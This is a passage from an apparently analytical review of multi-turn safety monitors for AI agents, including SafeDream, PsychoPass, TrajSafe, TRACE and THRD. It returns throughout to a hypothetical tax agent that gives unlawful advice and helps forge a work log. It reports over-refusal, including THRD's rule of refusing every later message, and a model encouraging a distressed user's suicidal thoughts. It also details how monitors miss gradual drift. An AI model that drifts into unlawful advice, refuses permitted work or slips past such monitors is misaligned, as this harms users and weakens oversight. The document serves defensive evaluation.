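Here g is the systematic tendency of divergence D to rise or fall, η is random variation and δ is the effect of any corrective step, such as a reminder of the goal. If g is positive when D is low and negative when D is high, D tends toward a level D* where the expected change is zero. For example, if we invent the function g(D) = 10 − 0.5D, D* is 20. On average, a divergence of 30 would then fall by 5 in the next turn, and a divergence of 10 would rise by 5.

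They also give a bound on the distance from that level, where λ is between 0 and 1, ε is the largest random disturbance and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

The starting gap shrinks each turn, and noise keeps some distance open. But if the reminders are stronger than the noise, the last term is negative, and after enough turns the bound would fall below zero, which is impossible for a distance. Dongre and colleagues present the bound as an aid to interpretation, and it can't be used for more than that.

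In one experiment, models had to write exactly three bullet points of 100 to 200 words in a formal academic tone while the user kept asking for a more conversational tone or personal anecdotes. This resembles a conversation in which a user gradually pushes an agent off its rules. Over eight turns, the average divergence settled at about 15 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

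The other experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The tested models played the customers, so the experiment measured how well a customer stuck to a goal. In a tax conversation, the customer's role corresponds to the designer's, not the agent's. Divergence again stayed within a fairly narrow band, and in some cases fell slightly.

Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 usually reduced the divergence, by up to 30 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and another model rated the replies higher. In some cases, the divergence began to rise again afterwards. This is some evidence that a reminder can work in the middle of a conversation, which the hiring experiment by Nghiem and colleagues could not test. A tax agent might need a reminder of the exclusive-use rule just before it adds up the deductions.

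The evidence for a pull toward a stable level is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in divergence at each turn, ΔD = a + bD, and interpreted a negative b as a restoring force. But measurement noise produces a negative b on its own, even if the underlying divergence is rising steadily, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. The flat averages are better evidence, though eight turns is a short span for ruling out slow drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* lends some support. It found that recent models largely kept to their original goal under adversarial pressure in a simulated stock-trading task, but that this robustness was brittle.

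A stable level of divergence isn't necessarily safe either. Much of the gap between Llama and GPT-4.1 may come from different habits of phrasing, which have nothing to do with the user's goal. In a tax conversation, an agent could diverge only slightly from the reference and still make the return false by getting one figure wrong, as happens with the home office at turn 6. An agent that inflates the husband's job description at turn 5 and then stands by it has also reached a stable level.

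The reference model also reads the tested model's earlier replies. If the transcript already contains the false total, GPT-4.1 might well enter it in the return at turn 7, and both models would give the same wrong answer. A developer could reduce this problem by giving the reference model only the designer's messages and the relevant law.

### A direction inside the model

The reference can also be a pattern in the model's internal activity. As a model writes, it computes lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can look for directions in them that correspond to a trait or a role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates a model's usual behaviour as a helpful assistant from the other characters it can play. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

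The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or an oracle, and asked it 240 questions under five instructions for each role. A judge model removed replies that didn't express the role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and for replies the model gave as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the average for the ordinary replies minus the average for the fully played roles. Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a number that falls as the model moves away from its usual character. The axis is fixed before any conversation begins, so it can't shift as the model drifts.

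Lu and colleagues pushed the models' activations along the axis as they wrote, to check that it affects behaviour. A small push away from the assistant end made the models more likely to fully take on another identity, and a larger one often produced a mystical or theatrical style.

In longer conversations, the models moved away from the assistant end of the axis when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. With one simulated distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from that end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Activation capping, which limits activations to a normal range along the axis, mitigated this. Across the researchers' tests, capping reduced harmful or bizarre replies, including replies to users who tried to break the safety rules by assigning the model a persona, and did not make the models less capable.

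The designer's conversation is closer to bounded tasks, how-to questions and coding than to emotional disclosure or talk about the model's own nature. Those practical conversations kept the models in their usual character. A consultant is also one of the roles nearest the assistant end of the axis. An agent that helps add up the wrong deductions is still acting like a consultant, so its activations might not move at all, in which case capping them would change nothing.

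A frightened taxpayer might be an exception. If the designer wrote at turn 8 that the audit was keeping her awake and that she could lose her home, the conversation would begin to resemble those in which the models drifted. It is unknown whether that would make an agent more likely to forge a work log.

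## Tests of monitors that compute a running score

Several monitors compute a running score for a conversation and raise an alarm when the score gets too high. On conversations written to steer a model step by step into harmful replies, the best of them raised the alarm about one turn early. It also raised false alarms in 7 to 8 percent of harmless conversations. It would probably miss turn 6, because it was trained on harm labels that don't take earlier turns into account.

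### From a model's internal activity to an alarm

SafeDream, which Yan and colleagues built around CUSUM, makes a decision each time the user sends a message, before the agent replies:

1. A fixed copy of the open model Qwen2.5-7B reads the conversation so far, including the new message. SafeDream records the 3,584 numbers that describe the model's activity at its 19th layer.
2. It measures this activity along five directions that earlier research linked to refusing harmful requests, and a small network extracts another 64 numbers. Together these 69 numbers are the "safety state".
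3. A second small network turns the safety state into a risk score.
4. CUSUM accumulates these scores from turn to turn and raises an alarm if the total G reaches the threshold.
5. If G is in a middle range just below the threshold, SafeDream simulates eight harmful and eight harmless continuations of three turns each. It raises an early alarm if the harmful ones end much worse.

The simulations produce no text. SafeDream draws user messages at random from its training conversations, in numerical form, and a network with 1.2 million parameters predicts the safety state that would follow each one. The monitor then compares the final totals:

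V = average final G after harmful messages − average final G after harmless messages

In the designer's conversation, G is 3.15, below a threshold of 4.5. If the harmful continuations end at 9 on average and the harmless ones at 3.5, V is 5.5, and SafeDream can raise the alarm without waiting for another turn.

These numbers rest on the assumption that the user's messages determine how the conversation goes. In the designer's case the agent goes wrong without being pushed, so even harmless messages might lead to an average total of 8. V would then be only 1, and the simulations would give no early warning. G could still reach the threshold by itself, but SafeDream's simulations seem better suited to a user who pushes than to an agent that drifts on its own.

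### How early the alarms came

Yan and colleagues used three datasets of conversations written to steer a model step by step. XGuard-Train has 30,695 conversations in 13 risk categories, averaging about five turns. SafeDialBench has about 4,000 in two languages, and SafeMTData has about 1,700, averaging nearly nine turns. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a harmless one on the same topic with a similar number of turns, so a monitor can't succeed just by recognizing dangerous topics. A tax test would need the same pairing, since lawful and unlawful conversations can both be about home offices.

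The researchers measured the detection lead as the number of turns from a monitor's alert to the first reply that at least two of three harm classifiers flagged. The table gives the average lead and the false-positive rate.

| Monitor | XGuard-Train | SafeDialBench | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | 1.11 / 7.9% | 1.20 / 6.6% | 1.06 / 8.0% |
| TARS | 0.38 / 5.9% | 0.55 / 5.7% | 0.31 / 4.2% |
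| SelfDefend | −0.07 / 22.0% | −0.18 / 11.5% | −0.35 / 23.8% |
| WildGuard | −0.53 / 22.4% | −0.89 / 17.7% | −0.68 / 19.4% |

The comparison included five guard models that check each turn alone, among them SelfDefend and WildGuard. All five had negative leads on every dataset. It also included three methods that retrain the agent itself to resist harmful requests. One of these was TARS, and the researchers counted its refusals as alarms. SafeDream caught 89 to 92 percent of the harmful conversations.

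The comparison favours SafeDream somewhat. Yan and colleagues trained it on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, but used the guard models as published. A guard that checks for harmful replies can also hardly raise a correct alarm before one appears. The formula for the average lead subtracts the turn of the alarm, so it doesn't specify how to count the roughly one in ten conversations in which SafeDream never raised one.

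On XGuard-Train, removing CUSUM from SafeDream increased the lead to 1.49 turns but raised the false-positive rate from 7.9 to 13.8 percent, the trade-off the theory predicts. The version without CUSUM also caught 94 percent of harmful conversations, compared with 89 percent for the full system, so a stricter threshold might have removed many of its false alarms too. Removing the five refusal directions instead cut the lead to 0.33 turns and raised the false-positive rate to 15.5 percent. As in Itkin's tests, the quality of the scorer mattered more than adding up the scores.

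Without the simulations, the lead fell to 0.53 turns. When SafeDream simulated harmful continuations without harmless ones for comparison, the false-positive rate rose to 25.6 percent, presumably because many innocent conversations look dangerous if the next three messages come from someone trying to cause harm.

Removing the simulations altogether also raised the false-positive rate, to 10.2 percent. This is odd because, under SafeDream's alarm rule, simulations can add alarms but never cancel one. The lower rate with simulations must therefore have another cause, probably training, because the simulated conversations also help train the risk scorer.

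Yan and colleagues have some evidence that SafeDream does not tell harmful conversations from harmless ones by GPT-4o's writing style alone. They measured AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SafeDream's AUROC on XGuard-Train was 0.908. It fell to 0.633 when they shuffled the turns, and a version that processed each turn separately got 0.517. A monitor that relied on style alone should have done about as well after either change.

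The harmless conversations were probably easier than real ones, though. If any of the three classifiers flagged a turn, GPT-4o had to write a new conversation. This would have removed some harmless exchanges that sound suspicious, which could easily include a nervous taxpayer's questions about audits.

### Labels that ignore the guest bed

HarmBench's classifier, GPT-4o and MD-Judge determined when harm began, each using only the text of the current reply. In the designer's conversation, all three would probably not flag turn 6, and they might flag nothing before the backdated work log at turn 8.

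In that case, the dataset would mark turn 8 as the start of harm. An alarm at turn 7 would count as a lead of +1, although the agent had already given unlawful advice at turn 6 and the true lead was −1.

The risk score is also trained on these labels. Qwen reads the whole conversation, so its internal activity may well encode that the room has a bed. But the scorer is trained to predict the verdicts of classifiers whose input didn't mention the bed, so training doesn't reward it for using that information. A scorer with memory also needs labels that take earlier turns into account.

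SafeDream's lead depends heavily on this choice of label. On XGuard-Train, it falls from 1.11 turns to −1.53 if one classifier's flag is enough to count as harm, and rises to 1.54 if all three classifiers must agree. Yan and colleagues note that SafeDream outperforms its strongest rivals under every definition, which supports their ranking of the methods. But a developer of a tax assistant needs to know whether the alarm comes before the false return, and the 2.6-turn drop is about half the length of a typical XGuard-Train conversation.

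Tax experts could relabel the turns using all the facts given so far, and a developer could retrain SafeDream on the result, but it might still not work well. The five directions come from a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a request for the largest total deduction contains nothing for the model to refuse. The researchers also tested SafeDream with only one model, and a developer would have to find the directions again for another. SafeDream is fast, taking under 5 milliseconds per turn for a prediction and under 100 more when it runs the simulations.

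### When the score is mostly counting turns

A monitor can do without internal activity if it looks at how the messages themselves change. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, represented each message as a point in a space of up to 4,096 dimensions and the conversation as a path through these points. They placed the points in two ways, one based on which words a message contains and the other on a language model's representation of its meaning. Then they measured the path's shape. If message i is at point v(i) and there are N messages:

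Path length L = |v(2) − v(1)| + |v(3) − v(2)| + … + |v(N) − v(N−1)|

Displacement D = |v(N) − v(1)|

Directness = D / L

In two dimensions, three messages at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (3, 0) give a path length of 5 + 4 = 9, a displacement of 3 and a directness of 3/9, or one third. Other features include the average step, how much the steps vary, whether the path loops back, and the longest stretch over which one coordinate keeps falling.

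The researchers generated 7,525 conversations of at most eight turns, each designed to steer one of four models step by step. A judge model classified 69.6 percent of them as successful. Simple classifiers predicted success from the path features with an AUROC of 0.991.

Almost all of this came from conversation length. A conversation stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed one always ran to eight. Removing the number of turns from the classifier's input made no difference, because the input still included path length, which grows with every turn.

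Ozmen and Majumdar then compared only the first six turns of conversations with at least six turns. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The best classifier's predictions of success were right about 32 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for predicting success every time. They calculated that conversation length had accounted for 95 percent of the original signal, measured as the squared separation between the two groups.

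The control for length left only about 640 of some 5,240 successful conversations, so the result provides little evidence about the rest, which were too short to include.

Some signal did appear early. The AUROC was 0.61 after two turns, 0.65 after four and 0.70 after six. Llama Guard 4, a guard model that judges content, got 0.49 after two turns and 0.58 after six. Ozmen and Majumdar explain the early signal with a bound on the error rate of a classifier that uses one feature:

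P(error after k turns) ≤ exp(−Δ(k)² / 8σ²)

Here Δ(k) is the gap between the feature's averages in the two groups after k turns, and σ measures the spread within each group. The bound guarantees an error rate of at most 10 percent only if the gap is at least σ√(8 ln 10), or about 4.3σ. But even all the features combined reach an AUROC of only 0.70, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.74σ. For a gap that small, the bound guarantees only an error rate below 93 percent, while random guessing would give 50 percent. If the features follow bell curves, the actual error rate would be about 36 percent. The bound is valid, but it can't explain why two turns would be enough.

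A larger gap in the evidence is that PsychoPass included no harmless conversations. Ozmen and Majumdar compared successful attempts to steer the model with failed ones, so they have no false-positive rate for people who aren't trying to steer it.

A taxpayer with a rental house, a business and a foreign bank account asks more questions than one with a single salary, and also has more opportunities to evade tax. If the drifting conversations in a training set are longer than the lawful ones, a classifier could learn to flag complicated returns rather than drift. Ozmen and Majumdar sensibly recommend reporting results both with and without matching the two groups for length.

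Controlling for length doesn't always remove most of the signal. *Goal-Drift Probes* describes simple classifiers that read the internal activity of an agent doing simulated household tasks. They predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989, which stayed at or above 0.939 after the researchers removed all linear information about the step number. But failing at a task is different from doing harm, since the designer's agent completes its task even though the return is false.

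### Whether distance can separate planning from evasion

The most obvious running score for drift is how far a conversation has moved from its starting point. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, combined this distance with two other signals in a framework they call Conversational Risk Accumulation. If e(0) is a list of numbers representing the user's opening request and e(t) represents the conversation at turn t, the drift signal is:

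S₁(t) = 1 − e(0) · e(t) / (|e(0)| |e(t)|)

It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. The information signal, S₂, tracks what the agent has disclosed about each person, organization or place. More sensitive details count for more, and the score rises faster as a profile nears completion. The compliance signal, S₃, rises when the agent refuses or hedges less often over a window of about six turns. A weighted sum combines them:

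Risk(t) = 0.35 × S₁(t)/2 + 0.45 × S₂(t) + 0.20 × s(S₃(t))

The function s maps the compliance signal to a value between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when there is no trend. With invented values of 0.4 for drift and 0.1 for information, and no trend in refusals, the risk is 0.07 + 0.045 + 0.10 = 0.215. The suggested warning threshold is 0.45.

Two of the signals would contribute little in the designer's case. The compliance signal measures whether refusals become rarer, but her agent never refuses anything. This signal was also unreliable in a check by Mishra and colleagues, in which its keyword-based detector agreed with a guard model on only 11.5 percent of 200 turns. The information signal measures what the agent reveals, but in a tax conversation the user supplies most of the sensitive facts. The score would therefore depend mostly on the drift signal.

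The researchers built a benchmark of 1,200 conversations, half of them harmful. The harmful and harmless conversations covered the same topics, and each had eight user turns. The drift signal did poorly by itself, with an AUROC of 0.553, and the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.598. A threshold that caught 90 percent of the harmful validation conversations flagged two thirds of the harmless test conversations.

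On real chats, the weighted sum did worse than chance. Mishra and colleagues compared 750 harmful conversations with 132 ordinary ones of the same length and found an AUROC of 0.083, which means the ordinary conversation scored higher in about 92 percent of harmful-ordinary pairs. Ordinary users change the subject, and the drift signal responds to that.

Lawful and unlawful advice can also have very similar wording. The word-based version of PsychoPass deletes common English words before comparing messages, and standard lists of these words include "do", "not" and "the". With such a list, "Report the cash income" and "Do not report the cash income" become identical, so the distance between them is zero. "Keep a mileage log" shares no words with either, so it is as far as possible from both. A representation based on meaning would do better on this example, but would still place the two sentences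 about cash income close together.

No distance computed from turn 6 alone could detect the designer's problem, because the same reply would be lawful if there were no guest bed.

A developer could test how much this matters using pairs of tax conversations that differ in one decisive fact, along with lawful conversations that move from mileage to penalties to audits. If the unlawful conversation in each pair has the greater distance only about half the time, the measure does no better than chance at telling the two apart. The benchmark results of Mishra and colleagues suggest this is likely.

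They got much better results by replacing the weighted sum with a small network that learns from the order of the signals. Its AUROC on the benchmark was 0.993, though it dropped to 0.829 when GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased the templates used to write the conversations. A variant trained to ignore which kind of threat it was seeing scored 0.919 on both versions. (A language model that simply read each transcript scored 1.000, so the benchmark isn't hard for a monitor that can read.)

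The learned network has two weaknesses that matter for tax:

- It does badly on kinds of harm that it hasn't trained on. With four kinds in training and a fifth held out, the average AUROC was about 0.63, and on two of the five kinds it was below 0.5. Tax evasion would be an unfamiliar kind unless a developer wrote training conversations for it.
- Its thresholds don't transfer well. On harmful conversations written by people, it had an AUROC of 0.919, but the threshold chosen on the synthetic benchmark caught only 21 percent of them.

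The variant was even more sensitive to the threshold on ordinary chats. At 0.476 it flagged every one, and at 0.492 it flagged none. Mishra and colleagues present the higher threshold as ready for deployment, reporting that it caught all the harmful conversations in the benchmark's test set, compared with 90 percent at the lower threshold. The two figures can't both come from the same test, because a monitor can't catch more conversations at a higher threshold. The 90 percent may be the target they tuned for. The higher threshold is only 0.016 above one that flagged every ordinary chat, so it needs testing on tax conversations before anyone relies on it.

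### A score that never falls

A CUSUM total can fall even when suspicion is still justified, as it did when five questions about mileage brought the designer's total back to zero. A score that can't go down as a conversation continues avoids this. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes one called the Intent Drift Score, which combines signals about meaning, structure and timing. Its correlation with human ratings of drift was above 0.82, and the paper lists financial decision-making as one use.

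A running total would keep whatever the inflated job description added at turn 5, however many routine questions followed. But it can also cause false alarms in long lawful conversations. If ordinary changes of subject add an average of 0.02 per turn and the alarm is set at 0.6, an honest taxpayer will trigger it after about 30 questions. A score that records only the highest reading so far rises more slowly, but each extra turn is still another chance for a false high reading.

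The score also doesn't fall when the agent corrects a mistake. If the agent noticed the guest bed at turn 7 and removed the home office from the total, the return would be right but the score would stay the same. This fits poorly with Dongre and colleagues' finding that a model's divergence from a reference can settle at a stable level or fall after a reminder. A developer could keep a permanent record of unresolved problems and let the rest of the score fade. The inflated job description would then stay on the record until someone corrected it, while the effect of a string of anxious questions would fade.

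Intent drift is departure from what the user wants. The designer asks for the largest total deduction at turn 6 and gets a very large one, so even a perfect intent-drift score might not flag the conversation.

### When drift is rare

Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. In real use, most tax conversations are presumably lawful, so even a small false-positive rate would produce far more false alarms than correct alarms.

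Assume that 1 tax conversation in 1,000 drifts into unlawful advice, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of these with SafeDream's false-positive rate of 7.9 percent. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 drift and the monitor catches 90. It also flags 7,892 of the 99,900 lawful ones. The share of alarms that are correct is:

90 / (90 + 7,892) = 1.1 percent

The answer depends heavily on the true rate of drift in tax advice, which is unknown. Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, and found 59 that escalated according to the dataset's moderation labels. Those labels would miss most bad tax advice, so the resulting rate is only a rough comparison. The table also includes this rate and an assumed high rate for a badly built agent.

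| Conversations that drift | Correct alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (assumed) | 4,500 | 7,505 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 90 | 7,892 | 1.1% |
| 59 in 200,000 (WildChat) | 27 | 7,898 | 0.3% |

The 7.9 percent false-positive rate comes from conversations of about five turns, and longer conversations would raise it. If every further five turns carried the same independent risk of a false alarm, the rate over 20 turns would be 1 − 0.921⁴, or 28 percent. If drift occurred in 1 conversation in 1,000, a developer who wanted half of all alarms to be correct would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09 percent over the whole conversation.

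Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on what an alarm does. At that rate there are about 88 false alarms for each correct one. If an alarm only makes the agent recheck its figures against the facts, 88 honest taxpayers wait a few extra seconds for every unlawful return it might prevent, which seems acceptable. The monitor would be unusable if an alarm locked people out of their returns the night before the deadline.

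## Tests of monitors that read the whole conversation and intervene

A language model that reads the designer's whole transcript can connect the guest bed in turn 2 with the room in the turn 6 total, which a running score built from separate turns can't do. It can also describe the problem to the agent, which can then ask the designer whether she uses part of the room only for work. Several groups have tested monitors that read the whole conversation and then try to change what the agent does, though apparently not on a contradiction like this one.

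### What the full transcript costs

Rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes a lot of computation. If each turn adds 300 tokens, the monitor processes 10,800 tokens over eight turns and 382,500 over 50, although the 50-turn transcript has only 15,000. Storing earlier computation avoids much of this repeated work, but the monitor still takes time to write its judgement. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card, mostly from analysing the history. That would add two or three minutes to the designer's conversation.

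A passing remark about a bed is also easier to miss in a long transcript. We can learn little about that from the tests described here, because their conversations typically have about ten turns or fewer.

The bigger problem is that models judge the same transcript very differently. In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several general-purpose models complete records of agents using software tools and asked whether the agent had done anything unsafe. About half the records in one benchmark, ATBench, were unsafe. GPT-5.2 flagged 80 percent of the unsafe ones, but its accuracy implies that it also flagged 76 percent of the safe ones. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 17 percent of the unsafe records and about 11 percent of the safe ones. The small model Qwen3-4B flagged everything. All three were right about half the time, roughly the same as random guessing.

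GPT-5.2 did better on another benchmark, with 74 percent accuracy, and newer models may improve on that. But a developer who simply asks a capable model to read the transcript could get constant alarms or almost none, depending on the model.

### Instructing the agent before it replies

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, trained a small model, TrajSafe, specifically to monitor whole conversations and intervene. When the user sends a message, TrajSafe reads it along with all the earlier messages, replies and its own past notes. It then either stays silent or gives the agent an instruction before the agent replies. Nobody tells TrajSafe whether the user has a harmful goal, so it has to infer this from the conversation.

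TrajSafe has twelve possible actions in five families:

- **Engage:** let the agent answer normally, or have it add a relevant fact or caution.
- **Probe:** have the agent ask what the request means, what the user's circumstances are, or where the conversation is heading.
- **Shape:** have the agent answer in general terms, give only the safe part, or reframe the answer.
- **Divert:** suggest a safer goal, send the user to a specialist, or refuse one part and offer help with a legitimate alternative.
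- **Refuse:** decline without offering an alternative.

In the first of two training stages, TrajSafe learned the actions and the format of its notes from 50 harmful and 50 benign scenarios. The researchers replaced each intervention in these examples with a randomly chosen one, so that the rarer kinds would appear often enough for TrajSafe to learn them.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on another 250 scenarios of each kind. At every turn TrajSafe wrote two alternative notes, the agent answered each, and the conversation branched. This let the researchers compare interventions that started from the same point. Each finished conversation earned a reward:

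R = 0.5 × (1 − h) + 0.5 × s

Here h is a classifier's harmfulness score for the conversation, from 0 to 1, and s measures whether TrajSafe intervened about as often as it should. If the user had a harmful goal, s is 1 for one or two interventions and 0 for none, and each intervention after the second lowers it by 0.3. If the goal was benign, s is 1 for no interventions and less than 0.3 otherwise.

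Guo and colleagues tested TrajSafe on 132 harmful and 146 benign scenarios that were not used in its training. These came from HarmAmp, their own benchmark of 432 harmful and 446 benign scenarios in 12 risk categories. A language model divided each scenario's goal into about four steps, and a simulated user worked through them with the agent. For comparison, the researchers also gave the agent each harmful goal in a single request.

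| Agent | Harmful help, single request | Harmful help, conversation | Harmful help, conversation with TrajSafe | Benign conversations with a refusal (without / with TrajSafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 86.4% | 9.9% | 8.9% / 11.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8% | 42.4% | 0.8% | 21.2% / 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.4% | 0.8% | 12.3% / 15.1% |

Some of the increase from single requests to conversations would have happened anyway, because a conversation gives the agent several chances to write something harmful. If each of four replies independently had a 9.9 percent chance of being harmful, Llama's rate for single requests, 34 percent of conversations would contain a harmful reply. The measured rate was 86 percent, so dividing up the goal evidently raised it too.

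Training greatly reduced how often the monitor intervened in benign conversations. A prompt-only version intervened in 94 to 96 percent of turns, much as Qwen3-4B flagged every record. The trained monitor, TrajSafe, intervened in 5 to 6 percent. It added 3.3 seconds to a turn that took 9.6 seconds without it.

The agents performed about as well as before on general tests. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Llama's accuracy fell from 68.7 to 68.3 percent and Qwen's from 72.1 to 71.9 percent. But the losses were concentrated in professional law and medicine. In medicine, TrajSafe sometimes treated an exam question as a real consultation and had the agent recommend a specialist. A tax agent that did this whenever a question became difficult would rarely give unlawful advice, but it would also be of little use.

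Guo and colleagues also used MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversations whose "inference memory" questions check whether a model uses details from earlier turns when a later request depends on them. This is close to the problem of combined facts. Llama answered 17.7 percent of these questions correctly alone and 16.8 percent with TrajSafe, while Qwen answered 52.2 percent correctly either way. So TrajSafe's access to the whole conversation didn't help the agents connect facts. This is unsurprising because TrajSafe was trained to prevent harm and intervened on only 4.4 percent of these questions.

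### When the user's goal is lawful

The designer's case is a more basic problem for TrajSafe. She just wants her tax return done, so a researcher would presumably label her goal benign. TrajSafe's reward would then discourage it from stopping the false deduction.

If TrajSafe stays silent for all eight turns, s is 1 and its reward is 1 − h/2, where h is the classifier's harmfulness score for the conversation. If it intervenes once and prevents all the harm, s is 0.3 × 7/8, or about 0.26, and the reward is 0.63. Silence therefore gets the higher reward unless the classifier gives the uncorrected conversation a harmfulness score above about 0.74. A classifier that misses the guest bed might well give it a lower score. For tax, a developer should reward an intervention when the agent's reply would otherwise have been unlawful on the facts so far, whatever the user intended.

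Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, make a similar assumption about where the danger comes from. In their method there is no separate monitor. The agent itself reviews the conversation before each reply and lists any signs of manipulation. It then makes the strongest case for an innocent reading and for a harmful one, and scores how plausible each is from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation an overall score from 1 to 5, which determines what it does:

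| Score | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | Answer fully |
| 2 | Sensitive but benign | Answer fully |
| 3 | Heading toward harm | Give limited, general help |
| 4 | Disguised request for harmful content | Decline or redirect |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Decline or redirect |

The middle scores depend on two tests. A conversation gets at least a 3 if the turns together show a harmful direction that no single turn would show. It gets a 4 if a natural, helpful answer to the current message would have to contain seriously harmful material.

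As an illustration, the designer's eight turns might score as follows:

| Turns | Likely score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | She asks ordinary questions about deductions, invoices and wages. |
| 5 | 2 | She volunteers that her husband does little, which is hardly a sign of bad intent. |
| 6 | 2 or 3 | A natural answer would be the largest lawful total. The inflated job description in the agent's previous reply might justify a 3. |
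| 7 | 4 | Entering the turn 6 figures would make the return false, if the agent remembers the bed. |
| 8 | 4 | A record that supports the husband's pay would need invented hours. |

Turn 6 can't reach a score of 4 because there is nothing wrong with the request, and the scale has no score for an honest question that is about to get an unlawful answer. A tax version would need to apply the second test to the agent's draft, to check whether the draft is unlawful on the facts so far. An agent that overlooked the bed while drafting might overlook it again when checking, which is a good reason to give the check to a separate monitor.

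The boundary between 3 and 4 is also where graders are most likely to disagree about what to do. Two trained annotators and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the training data, scored the same 200 conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, the annotators' agreement with each other on the choice of action was 0.92, while Claude's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.81. Miah and colleagues explain that a one-point disagreement between 3 and 4 changes limited help into a refusal.

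### Training against a reminder

The simplest alternative is to tell the agent to watch where the conversation is going. Miah and colleagues tested this by reminding Llama 3.1 8B to review the entire history before each reply and to decline if the conversation was heading toward harm. They compared the reminder with TRACE using seven automated methods for getting harmful help from a model over several turns.

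| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful goals achieved | Harmless but sensitive-sounding questions answered fully |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Reminder | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

The reminder left the agent fairly easy to misuse and made it much less helpful. A tax agent given this reminder might refuse to answer many honest questions about audits and penalties.

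The comparison slightly favors TRACE, because its training data came from five of the seven methods. On those five, TRACE cut the average success rate from 48 percent with the reminder to 13 percent. On the other two, the rate fell from 33 to 20 percent. The same training also lowered the average rate on another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0 to 13.8 percent.

TRACE also rates how plausible an innocent explanation is, which may be its most useful feature for tax. When the harmful reading scored a middling 5 or 6, the agent tended to decline if the innocent reading scored 2 and to answer if it scored 8. The nervous taxpayer's worry about an audit would be one such innocent explanation.

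### Checking the reply as well as the request

THRD, the monitor that Ma and colleagues built, comes closer to judging the agent's own conduct. It needs no training and asks a language model three separate questions:

1. How risky is the user's new message, from 1 to 5?
2. Does the history show harmful intent?
3. Could the agent's last reply help someone do harm?

If R is the score for the new message, THRD calculates the total risk as:

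F = R + [1 − (R − 1)/4] × √(αH² + βP²)

H has a fixed positive value if THRD flagged the history, and P has the same value if THRD flagged the previous reply. Otherwise, each is 0. The weights α and β set how much H and P count. THRD adds a small penalty if F has not fallen over three consecutive turns. The agent answers normally if F is at most 2, gives a restricted answer if F is above 2 but at most 3.5, and refuses if F is above 3.5.

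The term in square brackets gives earlier turns full weight when the new message looks harmless and no weight when it already scores 5. This helps at turn 7, where the designer only asks the agent to fill in a form. With invented settings of 2 for the fixed value and 0.5 for both weights, suppose turn 7 scores R = 2 and THRD has flagged the reply at turn 6. F is 2 + 0.75 × 1.41, or 3.06, so the agent gives a restricted answer. Without the flag, F would be 2 and the agent would fill in the form.

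THRD checks each reply after the user has received it, so the reply counts only at the next turn. Ma and colleagues chose this to avoid checking and rewriting every reply before sending it. They also argue that one partly helpful reply rarely completes a harmful plan but does show where the conversation is going. In the designer's case, the delay would be tolerable because she sees the false total one turn before the agent enters it in the return. The check would come too late if the agent calculated the total and filed the return in the same turn.

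The reply check contributed to THRD's performance. Against one automated method for steering a model toward harm, Llama 3 8B gave harmful help in 86.7 percent of cases without protection and 1.6 percent with THRD. Removing the reply check raised the rate to 17.1 percent, and removing the history check instead raised it to 26.1 percent.

But THRD checks a reply only when the user's message looks moderately risky, when the message looks very risky but the history doesn't, or late in a conversation. At turn 6, where the conversation crosses into evasion, the user's message looks innocent and only the reply is unlawful, so THRD might not check it.

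This evaluation also provides little evidence about slow drift. THRD first refused at turn 1 or 2 in 74 percent of the conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 91 percent of those with Llama, so most of the conversations turned suspicious quickly. Shuffling the earlier turns raised the rate of harmful help only slightly, from 0.7 to 1.3 percent for one model and from 0.8 to 1.2 percent for the other. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a more gradual approach over a longer conversation would be harder to detect.

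### Refusing for the rest of the conversation

After THRD refuses once, it refuses every later message without evaluating it. Ma and colleagues defend this rule as a way to stop people from rewording a request until it gets through, and removing the rule raised the rate of harmful help from 1.6 to 5.2 percent. But the rule could badly hurt honest users, and their test can't show how badly because it measured false refusals with single questions.

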